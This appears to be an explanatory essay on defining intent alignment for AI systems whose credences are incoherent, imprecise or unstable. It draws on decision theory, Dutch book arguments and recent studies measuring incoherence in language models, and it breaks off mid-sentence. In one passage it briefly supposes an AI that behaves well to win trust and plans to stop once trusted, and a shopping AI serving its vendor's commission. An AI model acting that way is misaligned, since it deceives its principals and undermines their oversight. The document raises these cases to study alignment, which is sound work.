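# Defining intent alignment for an AI system whose beliefs are incoherent or imprecise

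## What it means for an AI to act for someone by its own beliefs

Researchers in AI safety call an AI system *intent-aligned* if it tries to do what its principal wants. The principal is the person or group the system acts for, such as a user or a company. An intent-aligned system can still make mistakes. For example, an assistant that sends its user to the wrong hotel because a website listed the wrong address is still intent-aligned, because it was trying to do what the user wanted.

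Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, can make "trying" more precise. An aligned system would pick whatever is best for the principal in expectation, using its own beliefs as the probabilities. This works as long as the beliefs can serve as probabilities. If a system is 60% confident that it will rain and 20% confident that it won't, its beliefs can't be used this way, at least not directly, and it becomes unclear what the definition requires. Few people have written on this question, and most of the work that could help answer it is by philosophers and statisticians who had human or ideal believers in mind.

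### Christiano's definition

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposed the definition in a post, *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). He wrote that an AI A is aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." At the time he called this property simply "alignment", but he used the more specific name "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP.

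The name "intent alignment" is useful because people use "alignment" to mean many things. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, sort these meanings by what one is trying to align, and with what. They describe three ideals: systems that reliably do the tasks people set them, systems that don't worsen undesirable social trends, and systems that don't optimize for undesirable effects in the world. Under the ideal of task reliability, a system is misaligned insofar as its output falls short of the most competent output possible. Christiano's definition is far more forgiving. He wants to align the system's motives with whatever the principal wants.

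Christiano's model is a human assistant who is trying their hardest to do what H wants. Such an assistant may misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or not realize that H would mind it. Christiano even allows that an aligned AI might build an unaligned one while trying to build an aligned one. Teaching the assistant more about the world, or about H, would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. *Truthful AI* (2021), a report on AI systems that do not lie, likewise describes an intent-aligned system as one that intends to help its principal but may fail to, for instance through incompetence. Some critics doubt that motive and competence can be separated this cleanly. Christiano concedes that if an assistant can't even recognize H or communicate with H, it may not be meaningful to ask whether it is aligned with H. So the definition applies only to systems with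 some minimum of competence, and he doesn't say whether badly jumbled beliefs could put a system below that minimum.

Christiano also intends the definition *de dicto* rather than *de re*. These are philosophers' terms for two readings of a sentence like "A is trying to do what H wants". On the *de re* reading, A is trying to bring about the particular thing that H in fact wants. On the *de dicto* reading, A is aiming at "what H wants" under that description, whatever it turns out to be. In his example, A thinks that H likes apples and goes to the store to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Christiano counts this behavior as aligned. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) explains that A has to act on something like a hypothesis about what H wants, and that sharing H's tastes isn't enough.

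Christiano's definition therefore depends on the AI's beliefs about both the world and its principal. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* also quotes a 2020 definition by the researcher Evan Hubinger, which counts an agent as intent-aligned if the best policy for pursuing its "behavioral objective" is aligned with humans. (A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in every situation.) Hubinger's definition doesn't mention the agent's beliefs, so incoherent beliefs pose a less direct problem for it than for Christiano's, if they pose one at all.

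### The belief-relative criterion

Let $c(s)$ be the AI's credence in a state of the world $s$, meaning its degree of belief that $s$ is the actual state, written as a number from 0 to 1. Let $U_H(a,s)$ be the utility to the principal H if the AI does $a$ and $s$ is actual. On the belief-relative criterion, an AI is intent-aligned if the act it chooses is one that maximizes

$$\sum_{s} c(s)\,U_H(a,s).$$

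Each available act is scored by multiplying the AI's credence in each state by how good the act would be for the principal in that state, then adding up the results. The aligned AI chooses an act with the highest total. The formula separates motive from knowledge by using the principal's values and the AI's beliefs. If the AI's credences are badly wrong, the act may turn out badly, but the AI still satisfies the criterion, and more accurate credences would make it more useful without making it more aligned.

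We can capture the *de dicto* reading by letting the states include facts about H, such as "H prefers apples" or "H prefers oranges". Then $U_H(a,s)$ is how good the act $a$ would be for H if H's preferences were as $s$ describes them. If $U_H$ instead encoded H's true preferences, an AI that bought apples for an orange-lover would fail the test even if it believed that H preferred apples, which is the *de re* verdict that Christiano wanted to avoid. Suppose the AI has credence 0.9 that H prefers apples and 0.1 that H prefers oranges, and that the right fruit is worth 1 to H and the wrong fruit 0. Buying apples then scores 0.9 and buying oranges 0.1, so the aligned AI buys apples, whichever fruit H actually prefers.

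The same sum covers a case that Christiano raises about asking questions. An aligned AI, he says, should decide whether to ask H by weighing how much the decision matters, how confident it is already, and how annoying the question would be. If asking costs H 0.05 in annoyance and guarantees the right fruit, it scores 0.95 and beats buying apples straight away. If it costs 0.2, it scores 0.8 and the AI should just go to the store. (This does assume that one can measure H's possible preferences on a common scale, which is a real difficulty, though a separate one.)

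An early formal model of an AI in this position predates Christiano's post. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot in which the human's reward function determines both players' payoff, but the robot doesn't initially know that function. In optimal play, the human actively teaches and the robot actively learns. The paper shows that finding the best joint strategy reduces to solving a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard problem in which an agent acts without seeing the full state of the world. The usual way to solve such a problem is to have the agent keep a probability distribution over what it can't see, so the assumption of well-behaved probabilities was already present in this model.

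The belief-relative criterion is only one way to formalize Christiano's definition, and the wording isn't his. His post contains no formula. He called his own definition "extremely imprecise" and hoped it would turn out to correspond to something more precise. He thought part of the problem was that it's unclear how to apply words like "intention" or "motive" to an AI system. It seems to be a mistake to equate a system's incentives with the objective that its training optimized. Evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that humans have an incentive to maximize it. He found "what H wants" even more problematic. The formula settles both matters by stipulating that trying means maximizing and that a utility function represents what H wants.

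If trying to help someone is defined as maximizing their expected utility by the AI's own credences, an AI can meet the definition by accident. Suppose a shopping AI cares only about its vendor's commission, and the product with the highest commission happens to be the best one for the customer. Its choice maximizes the customer's expected utility by its own credences, but it isn't trying to help the customer. A more worrying example is an AI that behaves well in order to win trust and plans to stop once it has enough. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) cites the legal philosopher Antony Duff's account of intention, on which an agent acts with the intention of bringing about X only if it wants X, believes that the action might bring X about, and acts because of that belief. The definition doesn't require the AI to want the person to benefit, or to act because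 it believes the action might benefit them.

Decision theorists are mostly comfortable using expected utility to assess the results of a decision procedure. The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* describes maximizing expected utility this way, and explains that rational agents need only act *as if* they maximized it. This is a reasonable view of rationality, but it is less satisfying for alignment because Christiano's definition is about motives. The formula is best seen as a test that an agent with the right motives and ordinary decision-making competence should pass, but that some agents with the wrong motives will also pass.

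### Formal accounts of intention

In *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), Kenton, Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind doubted that defining intention directly would work better. They liked the idea of splitting the problem into getting an agent to intend the right thing and making it competent enough to succeed, but wrote that nobody then knew how to "mathematically operationalize" what it means for an AI agent to have an intent. They added that asking the system what it is trying to do wouldn't help, because one wouldn't know whether to trust the answer.

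Three years later, in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) proposed a definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent were it also certain to produce that outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends the payout. He would still start the fire if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend that loss.

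The formal version uses a causal model of the agent's situation. An agent following policy $\pi$ intentionally causes a set of outcomes $Y$ if there is an alternative policy $\hat{\pi}$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[U \text{ with } Y \text{ held at the values it takes under } \pi],$$

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. (The full definition also restricts $Y$ to particular circumstances.) The causal model represents the agent's own picture of the world, and this matters to the result. In one of their examples Louis, on his way to kill his uncle, loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He didn't intend to kill his uncle *that way*, because in his picture of the world the pedestrian and the uncle were different people.

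Ward and colleagues also give a version based only on behavior. They prove that it agrees with the subjective one if the agent maximizes expected utility under every change to its environment and switches policy only for a strict gain. In their test of GPT-4, the model told a user who asked about taking aspirin for a suspected heart attack to call emergency services. It recommended the aspirin when told that an ambulance was already on the way, and they infer that it intended the ambulance to come. But the test can give the wrong answer. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the definition, applied naively, implies that the model was trying to teach the user to make explosives.

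There is no consensus on this or any other formal definition of intention, and *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) still describes agreement on one as an open problem. The definition also wouldn't solve the problem for an AI with incoherent beliefs. It gives a better account of "because" but keeps the same assumption about belief, since both sides of the inequality are expected values and the model that represents the agent's beliefs includes a probability distribution.

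### Credences and Dutch books

The assumption has a standard form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the basic axioms of probability, which for credences come to this:

1. Every credence lies between 0 and 1.
2. A tautology, such as "it will rain or it won't", gets credence 1.
3. If A and B can't both be true, the credence in "A or B" is the credence in A plus the credence in B.

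The probability axioms require the credences in rain and in no rain to sum to 1, because exactly one of the two must be true. Credences are *coherent* if they obey the axioms or can be extended to a full set that does. Credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.2 in no rain are *incoherent* because they sum to 0.8, so no probability function matches them.

The words come from the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, who was concerned with credences that lead to a certain loss. If a bet pays 1 dollar when a proposition is true and nothing otherwise, someone with credence $q$ in the proposition should regard $q$ dollars as a fair price and be willing to buy or sell the bet at that price. Someone with credence 0.51 in a proposition and 0.51 in its negation will therefore pay 51 cents for a bet on each. Together the bets cost 1.02 dollars and return exactly 1 dollar, so the buyer loses 2 cents whatever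 happens. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that are each acceptable by the agent's credences but together certain to lose.

When the credences sum to less than 1, the bookmaker buys bets from the agent instead of selling them. An agent with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.2 in no rain will sell a bet that pays 100 on rain for 60, and a bet that pays 100 on no rain for 20. It collects 80 and must pay out 100 whether or not it rains. De Finetti proved that any credences that violate the axioms leave the agent open to some Dutch book. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, that if credences obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at the matching prices guarantees a loss.

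The theorem shows that an agent with incoherent credences will judge each of certain bets acceptable even though together they guarantee a loss. The agent loses money only if somebody offers it those bets and it accepts them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a generous bookmaker could instead take the other side of every bet and hand the agent a sure gain.

### What the formula presupposes

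The sum in the belief-relative criterion requires the AI to have exactly one credence $c(s)$ for each state $s$. But an AI's credence might be no more precise than "between a half and three quarters", or it might report 0.6 under one phrasing of a question and 0.4 under another. In the first case there would be no single $c(s)$ to put into the formula, and in the second there would be more than one.

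The numbers must also sum to 1 across the states, or the result isn't an average. For example, an act that leaves the principal with 50 units of utility in every state should have an expected utility of 50, but if the numbers sum to 0.8, the formula gives 40.

The formula also assumes that its answer doesn't depend on the choice of *partition*, a list of mutually exclusive possibilities of which one must be true. Coherent credences satisfy this assumption in simple cases. Suppose an AI has credence 0.6 in rain, and a bet pays 100 if it rains. The bet is worth 60. If rain is split into heavy rain, with credence 0.25, and light rain, with credence 0.35, the bet is worth 25 plus 35, which is also 60. The third axiom keeps the two totals equal. Even for coherent agents, some decision theories have to restrict the choice of partition. A forum post, *Decision theory and partition dependence*, mentions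 that James Joyce's version of causal decision theory gives the same value on every partition, while David Lewis's and Jordan Howard Sobel's need a rule about which partitions are allowable. The problem is worse for an agent that violates the third axiom, because its credences in heavy and light rain need not add up to its credence in rain.

If an AI's preferences satisfy certain postulates, its probabilities and utilities can be inferred from its choices, without finding them inside the AI. This follows from a theorem in Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). As Gaifman and Liu summarize it, such preferences determine a probability distribution over states and a utility for each consequence, such that expected utility reproduces the preferences. The theorem gives no such guarantee for an agent whose choices violate the postulates, which is the kind of agent in question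 here.

Recent work on alignment makes the same assumptions, sometimes explicitly. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) study when a person should delegate decisions to an AI. In the simplest case in their framework, which is very close to the belief-relative criterion, the AI shares the principal's payoffs, has its own probability function, and picks the option with the highest expected payoff by that function. In one example, the principal gives two states equal probability, and a bet on either pays 1 if right and −1 if wrong. The AI favors whichever state is actual, with credence 0.8 in one case and 0.9 in the other. The principal expects 0 from choosing alone and 1 from delegating, so she should delegate.

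The principal will be willing to delegate *every* decision to such an AI only if she has what is called total trust in it. This means that, for any quantity X and any threshold t, if she learned that the AI expects X to be at least t, she would also expect X to be at least t. The result comes from earlier work on deference by Kevin Dorst and others.

Herrmann and colleagues assume that both parties are Bayesian expected utility maximizers, meaning that each has a single probability function and chooses by expected utility. They admit that the assumption "rarely holds in practice", particularly for neural networks, which may have cyclic preferences (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) or behavior that shifts with context. Researchers have since measured incoherence in language models directly. Herrmann and colleagues defend the assumption as a benchmark for rational delegation and as a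 way to get a lower bound on the difficulty. If broad delegation requires near-perfect alignment even when the AI is a transparent Bayesian, it will hardly require less when the AI is an opaque system. This second argument is plausible as a claim about difficulty, but it doesn't settle what the conditions mean for an AI that isn't Bayesian. Total trust refers to what the AI expects X to be, and an AI with incoherent credences may not have one such expectation. Herrmann and colleagues leave the extension to non-Bayesian agents for future work.

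### A ticket that pays if it rains

A small example shows the problem. A purchasing assistant, an AI that spends money for its principal, has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and credence 0.2 that it won't. It can spend 72 units of the principal's money on a ticket that pays 100 if it rains and nothing otherwise, or it can decline. The assistant knows that the principal's utility is linear in money, so each unit is worth as much as any other. It decides only once, only one ticket is available, and buying it doesn't affect the weather. The principal's money changes as follows:

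| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the ticket | +28 | −72 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |

By this criterion, a coherent assistant should buy if its credence in rain is above 0.72 and decline if it is below. An assistant with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain computes 0.6 × 28 − 0.4 × 72 = −12 for buying, so it should decline. One with credences of 0.8 and 0.2 computes 0.8 × 28 − 0.2 × 72 = 8, so it should buy. The purchasing assistant has a credence of 0.6 in rain, like the first, and 0.2 in no rain, like the second.

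## How an AI's beliefs can fail to form one probability distribution

At least three conditions can lead the purchasing assistant to report 0.6 for rain and 0.2 for no rain. The most obvious is that its beliefs break the probability axioms. What the assistant believes depends on which condition it is in.

### Incoherent, imprecise and unstable credences

If the assistant's credences are *incoherent*, it really is 60% confident of rain and 20% confident of no rain, and it would give those numbers however anyone asked.

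An agent has *imprecise* credences if no single number represents its confidence. For example, someone drawing a ball from an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportions may have no exact credence that it will be red. The assistant's credences are imprecise if its reports are lower limits, meaning it is *at least* 60% confident of rain and *at least* 20% confident of no rain. Its confidence in rain then ranges from 60% to 80%. This doesn't violate any axiom, because a probability function could assign any number in that range to rain.

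An agent has *unstable* credences if the probability it gives a proposition changes with the wording of the question or anything else irrelevant to the answer. Suppose an agent gives 0.6 to rain and 0.4 to no rain when asked "Will it rain tomorrow?", but 0.8 to rain and 0.2 to no rain when asked "Will it stay dry tomorrow?" Each pair is coherent, but an examiner who asked the questions in separate conversations and recorded only the direct answers would have 0.6 for rain and 0.2 for no rain, which sum to 0.8 instead of 1.

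The difference affects whether the assistant should buy the ticket. A coherent assistant should buy it only if its credence in rain is above 0.72. If the assistant's credences are imprecise, its range includes 0.72, so it needs a further rule for choosing. If its credences are unstable, it should decline when the decision is framed as a question about rain and buy when it is framed as a question about dry weather, so whoever words the request determines which act counts as aligned. If its credences are incoherent, it holds both credences at once, and neither rewording the question nor widening the credences into a range will reconcile them.

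An examiner can help tell the conditions apart by asking for an upper limit as well as a lower one, or by repeating a question in several wordings. The conditions can also occur together. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) restates a test by the statistician Peter Walley, in which a set of intervals avoids a sure loss exactly when some probability function fits inside all of them. The intervals 0.6 to 0.7 for rain and 0.1 to 0.2 for no rain fail this test, because a credence of at most 0.7 in rain requires at least 0.3 in no rain. An AI with those intervals would be both imprecise and incoherent.

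### The largest guaranteed profit

Language models give incoherent probabilities. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that models of the time deviated from the rules of probability in much the same ways as people do, and that their repeated judgments of the same event varied. Later work measures the incoherence more exactly.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, score a set of forecasts by the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against them. Let $p_i$ be the model's probability for event $i$. Let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, where the outcomes are the finest possibilities that the events distinguish. The bettor puts a stake $b_i$ on each event, with a negative stake for a bet against it. The score is

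$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \,\le\, 1}\;\; \min_{j}\;\; \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i).$$

The sum is the bettor's profit in outcome $j$. The minimum is the bettor's profit in the worst outcome, and the maximum is the largest worst-case profit that any allowed set of bets achieves. The stakes can total at most 1, since otherwise the bettor could multiply any sure profit without limit. This is a linear program, which computers solve routinely. By de Finetti's theorem, the score is zero exactly when the forecasts are coherent.

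The best plan against the purchasing assistant is the Dutch book described earlier, which combines a bet that pays 100 on rain with a bet that pays 100 on no rain. It guarantees a profit of 20 on total stakes of 200, so the assistant's score is 0.1.

Andrews and Sarkar work through a case from their data. A model gave probability 0.4000 that a stock's return would fall in a range just below zero, 0.3833 that it would fall in a range just above zero, and 0.8167 that it would fall in the wider range made up of those two. The two narrow ranges don't overlap, so their probabilities should sum to 0.8167, but they sum to 0.7833. A bettor can profit from this by trading with the model at prices set by its probabilities. The bettor buys a third of a unit on each narrow range for a total of 0.2611 and sells a third of a unit on the wide range for 0.2722. If the return lands in either narrow range,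 the payouts cancel, and if it lands elsewhere, there are none, so the bettor keeps the difference of 0.0111 in every case.

The guaranteed profit also equals the distance between the model's forecast and the nearest coherent one, where distance means the largest difference in probability on any single event. In the stock example, the probabilities miss the required sum by 0.0334. Raising both narrow probabilities and lowering the wide one, each by about 0.0111, closes the gap. No smaller adjustment works, because three changes that are each below 0.0111 can't add up to 0.0334.

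The general argument goes as follows. Take any coherent forecast, and suppose that it differs from the model's by at most $d$ on every event. By the lights of that forecast, each unit staked at the model's prices has an expected profit of at most $d$. A profit that is guaranteed can't be larger than the profit one expects, so no bettor can guarantee more than $d$. This holds for the closest coherent forecast in particular, which puts a ceiling on the guaranteed profit. Andrews and Sarkar then use the minimax theorem, a standard result about two-player games, to show that the bettor can always reach the ceiling. (Other measures of distance can select a different coherent forecast as the closest.)

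A score of 0.1 therefore means that every coherent forecast differs from the scored credences by at least 10 percentage points on at least one event. The score depends on which events the examiner asks about, and adding events can raise it but not lower it. It also doesn't measure accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that all stocks will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

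### Forecasts of stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 stock-days (two stocks on each of 50 trading dates in late 2025). A typical prompt listed a stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming the stock, then asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in one of four ranges or in some combination of them. There are 14 such events, excluding the impossible one and the certain one. Each question went to a fresh session, so the model never saw its other answers. Across all variations, the study collected 365,100 answers from models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

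The average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002067 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. Mistral Small 3.2 was thus about 20 percentage points from coherence, twice as far as the purchasing assistant. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005, so it can't explain even the smallest average profit.

The models' coherence varied roughly a hundredfold, but their accuracy varied by only about a tenth. Their Brier scores, which average the squared difference between each probability and what happened, all lay between 0.1966 and 0.2157. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, though some models finished training after the test dates, which may have inflated their accuracy. Still, someone who chose between these models on accuracy alone would have little idea how well their credences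 fit together.

The remaining experiments used GPT-OSS-120B. Adding 16 questions about how two stocks would move together raised the guaranteed profit by 0.00244, which is more than the model's whole score on the basic test. Some of this increase could come from the larger number of questions, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared question sets of equal size. The sets with tighter logical connections still scored higher, by 0.00097 across two stocks and 0.0021 across two days.

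They also added short notes from the person requesting the forecast. In one note the person mentions having had coffee, and in another that their phone battery is at 70%. Most of the notes made the forecasts significantly less coherent, in some cases by an order of magnitude. The largest increases in incoherence came from a remark that the person's gut suggested about 70%, and from an expression of optimism about the stock. A note that appears in every prompt can reduce coherence by shifting all the answers in the same direction. If a mention of 70% pulls the model's answers toward 0.7 both for an event and for its opposite, they will sum to more than 1.

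It is less clear whether this model's credences are incoherent or unstable. Random variation explains little of the result, because 95% of the answers were identical across five repetitions. Yet the incoherence almost disappeared when the researchers put all 14 questions into a single prompt instead of asking them one by one. An evaluator who wants "the AI's own credences" therefore has to choose between the two sets of answers, and the data don't show which to use. Andrews and Sarkar claim only that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to its true beliefs. They also caution that they tested only stock returns, and that prompting could have different effects in other models.

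### Separating incoherence from instability

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, designed a test that separates the two conditions. It uses the law of total probability, which for an event $X$ and a list of exclusive and exhaustive possibilities $z$ requires

$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z).$$

In one item, several sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful or careless, and the prompt lists how often its past reports were correct. The correct probability that one of the sources, a newspaper, is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless, so the overall chance of closing is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or about 0.307. Potash asked the model for each of these probabilities in a separate call, then compared its direct answer for the overall chance with the one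 implied by its other answers. A model can pass even if all its answers are wrong, as long as they are consistent with each other.

Potash tested seven frontier models on 1,590 prompts each. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came closest to consistency, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. In log-odds, the scale that Potash mainly uses, these gaps are 0.08 and 0.12. Near a probability of one half, 0.1 in log-odds is about 2.5 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest gap, at 0.37 in log-odds. All the models did well on synthetic items that stated every number, where the task is a calculation. The gaps were largest on items with several linked claims and only verbal evidence, such as a statement that a source is "usually" right.

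Some of the items appeared in three wordings. If a model's answers only vary with the wording, its gaps will scatter around zero and average out, but if its judgments are inconsistent, the gap will stay on one side of zero in every wording. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 both had an average gap of 0.26. After Potash removed the variation due to wording, Gemini's gap was 0.28, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.40, while GLM's was 0.11, with an interval that reached zero. GLM's credences therefore look mostly unstable, whereas Gemini's look both unstable and incoherent. Averaging over several wordings would reduce GLM's gap much more than Gemini's.

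Potash detected persistent incoherence in four of the seven models, including a small amount in GPT-6.1 Sol. The estimates rest on only 83 comparisons per model and the intervals are wide, so the lack of a clear result for the other three isn't strong evidence that they are coherent. For every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, partly because when two estimates of the same quantity are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. When the gap was large, Gemini's direct answers tended to be further off, but for Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro it was the answers computed from the parts, so there was no general reason to treat one kind of answer as the model's real judgment and the other as a mistake.

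The three wordings were close variants, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that". Larger changes can matter more. Dragonevskiy tested four small open models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, in several question formats. Dragonevskiy had preregistered a rule to stop the project if the median guaranteed profit within a format was below 0.05, and it was for every model. A later exploratory analysis compared a Russian yes-or-no format with an English true-or-false format. A bettor who could trade the same proposition in both would have made an average profit of 0.15 against the smallest model and 0.064 against the largest. The low scores within a format also make the larger models look more coherent than they are, since a model that answers almost everything with near-certainty can satisfy many consistency checks without weighing any evidence.

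Dragonevskiy offers an explanation for why training on text might produce this instability. A corpus might have two authors, one who always asserts a certain claim and one who always denies it. Each has a style, but the style correctly identifies the author only 60% of the time. A model that predicts this corpus perfectly will give the claim 0.6 in one style and 0.4 in the other. A bettor who sells a bet on the claim at 0.6 and buys one at 0.4 keeps 0.2 whether or not the claim is true. More data won't change this, because both numbers are correct predictions of what the author will write. They are wrong only as credences in the claim, since a user's style is no evidence about whether the claim is true. If real models work this way, some of their unstable numbers aren't beliefs about the world, and an evaluator shouldn't use them in the belief-relative criterion.

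Outright self-contradiction is a cruder kind of instability. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) tests for it by repeatedly asking models the same questions, chosen so that neither ambiguity nor indifference could explain contradictory answers. It reports that frontier models rarely contradict themselves in this way, but models fine-tuned on narrow tasks often do. Alignment researchers use such fine-tuned models as test subjects, so their results may exaggerate how unstable ordinary systems are.

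### How the method of reading affects the result

An examiner can get a probability from a language model by asking it to write a number, or by reading off the probability it assigns to "yes" as the next word. Li, He and Li (2026) compared these two methods in *Beyond Calibration*, using 160 items with three mutually exclusive labels each, such as whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each label, they asked the model whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities should sum to 1.

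They ran the test on the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B and on Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Jev's answers missed the required sum by 0.064 on average, about five times what random variation between repeated calls would produce. Qwen's missed it by 0.122 when the model wrote out its probabilities and by 0.293 when the researchers read them from the next word. (Guaranteed profit on such a pair is half the miss, so the purchasing assistant, which misses by 0.2, falls between the two Qwen results.)

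Qwen's two sets of numbers also erred in opposite directions. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should sum to 1, but the written probabilities summed to about 1.05 on average and the next-word probabilities to about 0.74. In 196 of 480 pairs, the next-word method gave "no" for both the statement and its negation. These results are hard to reconcile as measures of the same beliefs, and Li and colleagues conclude that the incoherence comes partly from the method of reading and not only from the model's underlying judgment. Their sample is small and each question has only one wording, but one clear case is enough to support this conclusion.

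Jev did worse when more than two possibilities were involved. Its separate probabilities for the three labels summed to 1.14 on average, but its probabilities always summed to 1 when the researchers asked it to choose among the labels. The probabilities for the same label differed by 0.09 between the two formats. So a system may look coherent in one format only because that format forces the probabilities to sum to 1.

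Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that when a model's reported probabilities break an axiom, either the model's beliefs are incoherent or the method of reading them is unfaithful, or both, and the violation alone doesn't show which. They propose checking the method separately, for instance by testing whether a paraphrase changes the reported probability.

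Matta and colleagues ran their main experiments on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. When the model rated its own sampled answers to a factual question, its confidence in the rival answers should have summed to 1 but was off by about 5 on average, because it was nearly certain of each. They also estimated confidence by asking a question 16 times and counting how often each answer came up, so these estimates always sum to 1. They tested this sampling method on two-step questions and found that in 31% of cases the model was more confident about the whole question than about the second step alone when given the correct answer to the first. They count each such case as a violation of the axioms and attribute the failures to the model.

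This conclusion seems too quick. The counting method failed the paper's own check, since paraphrasing a question changed the estimates by 0.163 on average. The test, as described, can also catch a coherent model that has made an ordinary mistake. Suppose a model is asked where the director of a certain film was born. It is 90% sure that the director is Smith and knows that Smith was born in Paris, so it is at least 90% confident in "Paris". But the director is Jones. Given Jones's name, the model has no good idea where Jones was born, and its confidence drops to 40%. This breaks no axiom, because the model has learned that it was wrong about the director. Some of the 31% could be cases like this.

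### Whether stated probabilities are beliefs

All these measurements concern numbers that a model reports or that researchers extract from its output. Whether these numbers count as beliefs for intent alignment depends partly on whether they are related to what the model does. For example, an assistant might report a 0.6 probability of rain and then spend the principal's money as though rain were certain.

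Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, gave models medical cases and asked for the probability of a diagnosis in one session and for a decision in another. They first tested whether the decision helped them predict if the patient had the condition, beyond what the stated probability already told them. It shouldn't help if the stated probability is the belief behind the decision, because that probability should then contain everything the model knows about the diagnosis that affects its choice. The second test was whether the decisions shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. The tests have the advantage of not assuming any particular goal. If a model fails them, no approximately rational agent with those beliefs could have made its choices, whatever its goal.

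The stated probabilities failed the first check because the models' decisions carried information about the patient that those probabilities left out, though the difference was small for the strongest models. Passing would have shown less than failing does, because, as Yamin and colleagues note, an agent that acted and reported at random would pass, since an observer could learn nothing from its actions.

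Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number for each case could account for a model's answers to many different questions. They used 500 cases from each of three domains (kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments) and asked each model 16 questions per case. Some questions asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient given the relative harm of the two possible mistakes, or whether to take a bet at certain odds. They inferred the hidden number for each case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

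For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, and the probabilities these models wrote out were fairly good indicators of the hidden number. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, whose answers also depended more on whether the researchers framed a decision as a bet, a cost or a threshold. This is the best evidence so far that a strong model's stated probabilities are connected to its choices.

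The "coherence" that Smolin and Wilder find is weaker than obedience to the probability axioms. Their main analysis fits a separate threshold to each decision question, so it can predict a model's answers well even if the model acts at different odds on two equivalent questions. They also ran a stricter version with one rule for all the framings, and the most capable models still did well. But Smolin and Wilder, like Yamin and colleagues, ask for the probability of only one side of each issue. A model could therefore go undetected in both studies if it would give 0.6 to the patient having the disease and 0.2 to the patient not having it. An AI's credences could quite possibly guide its actions and still be incoherent.

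To apply the belief-relative criterion, an evaluator needs evidence of the AI's credences other than the choice being evaluated. Suppose the purchasing assistant buys the ticket for 72. If the evaluator assumes that the assistant was maximizing the principal's expected money, the purchase implies that its credence in rain was at least 0.72, and buying was the right choice given that credence. The assistant passes, but it would also have passed if it had bought the ticket to earn the vendor a commission. The evaluator could instead use the AI's stated probabilities, or its choices in other situations if there are independent grounds for thinking that it wasn't pursuing the commission there too.

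The evaluator must also decide when to read the beliefs, because they can change while a model reasons. Smolin and Wilder let a model begin its reasoning, split that reasoning into several continuations, and found that the model's beliefs shifted meaningfully. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses beliefs decoded from the model rather than stated by it. Before reasoning, the decoded beliefs were sharply concentrated and the model's actions often disagreed with them. After reasoning, the measured gap between belief and action fell from 0.467 to 0.268, and the beliefs became more spread out. A model might therefore fail the criterion when judged by the credences it had when the request arrived, but pass when judged by those it had when it acted. The later credences are the natural ones to use, since an assistant that thinks before it acts should act on what it concluded.

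## Applying the expected-utility formula to incoherent credences

Suppose an evaluator has established that the purchasing assistant's credences really are incoherent, and that when it acted they were 0.6 for rain and 0.2 for no rain. The simplest proposal is to put these numbers into the belief-relative criterion anyway. Buying the ticket then scores

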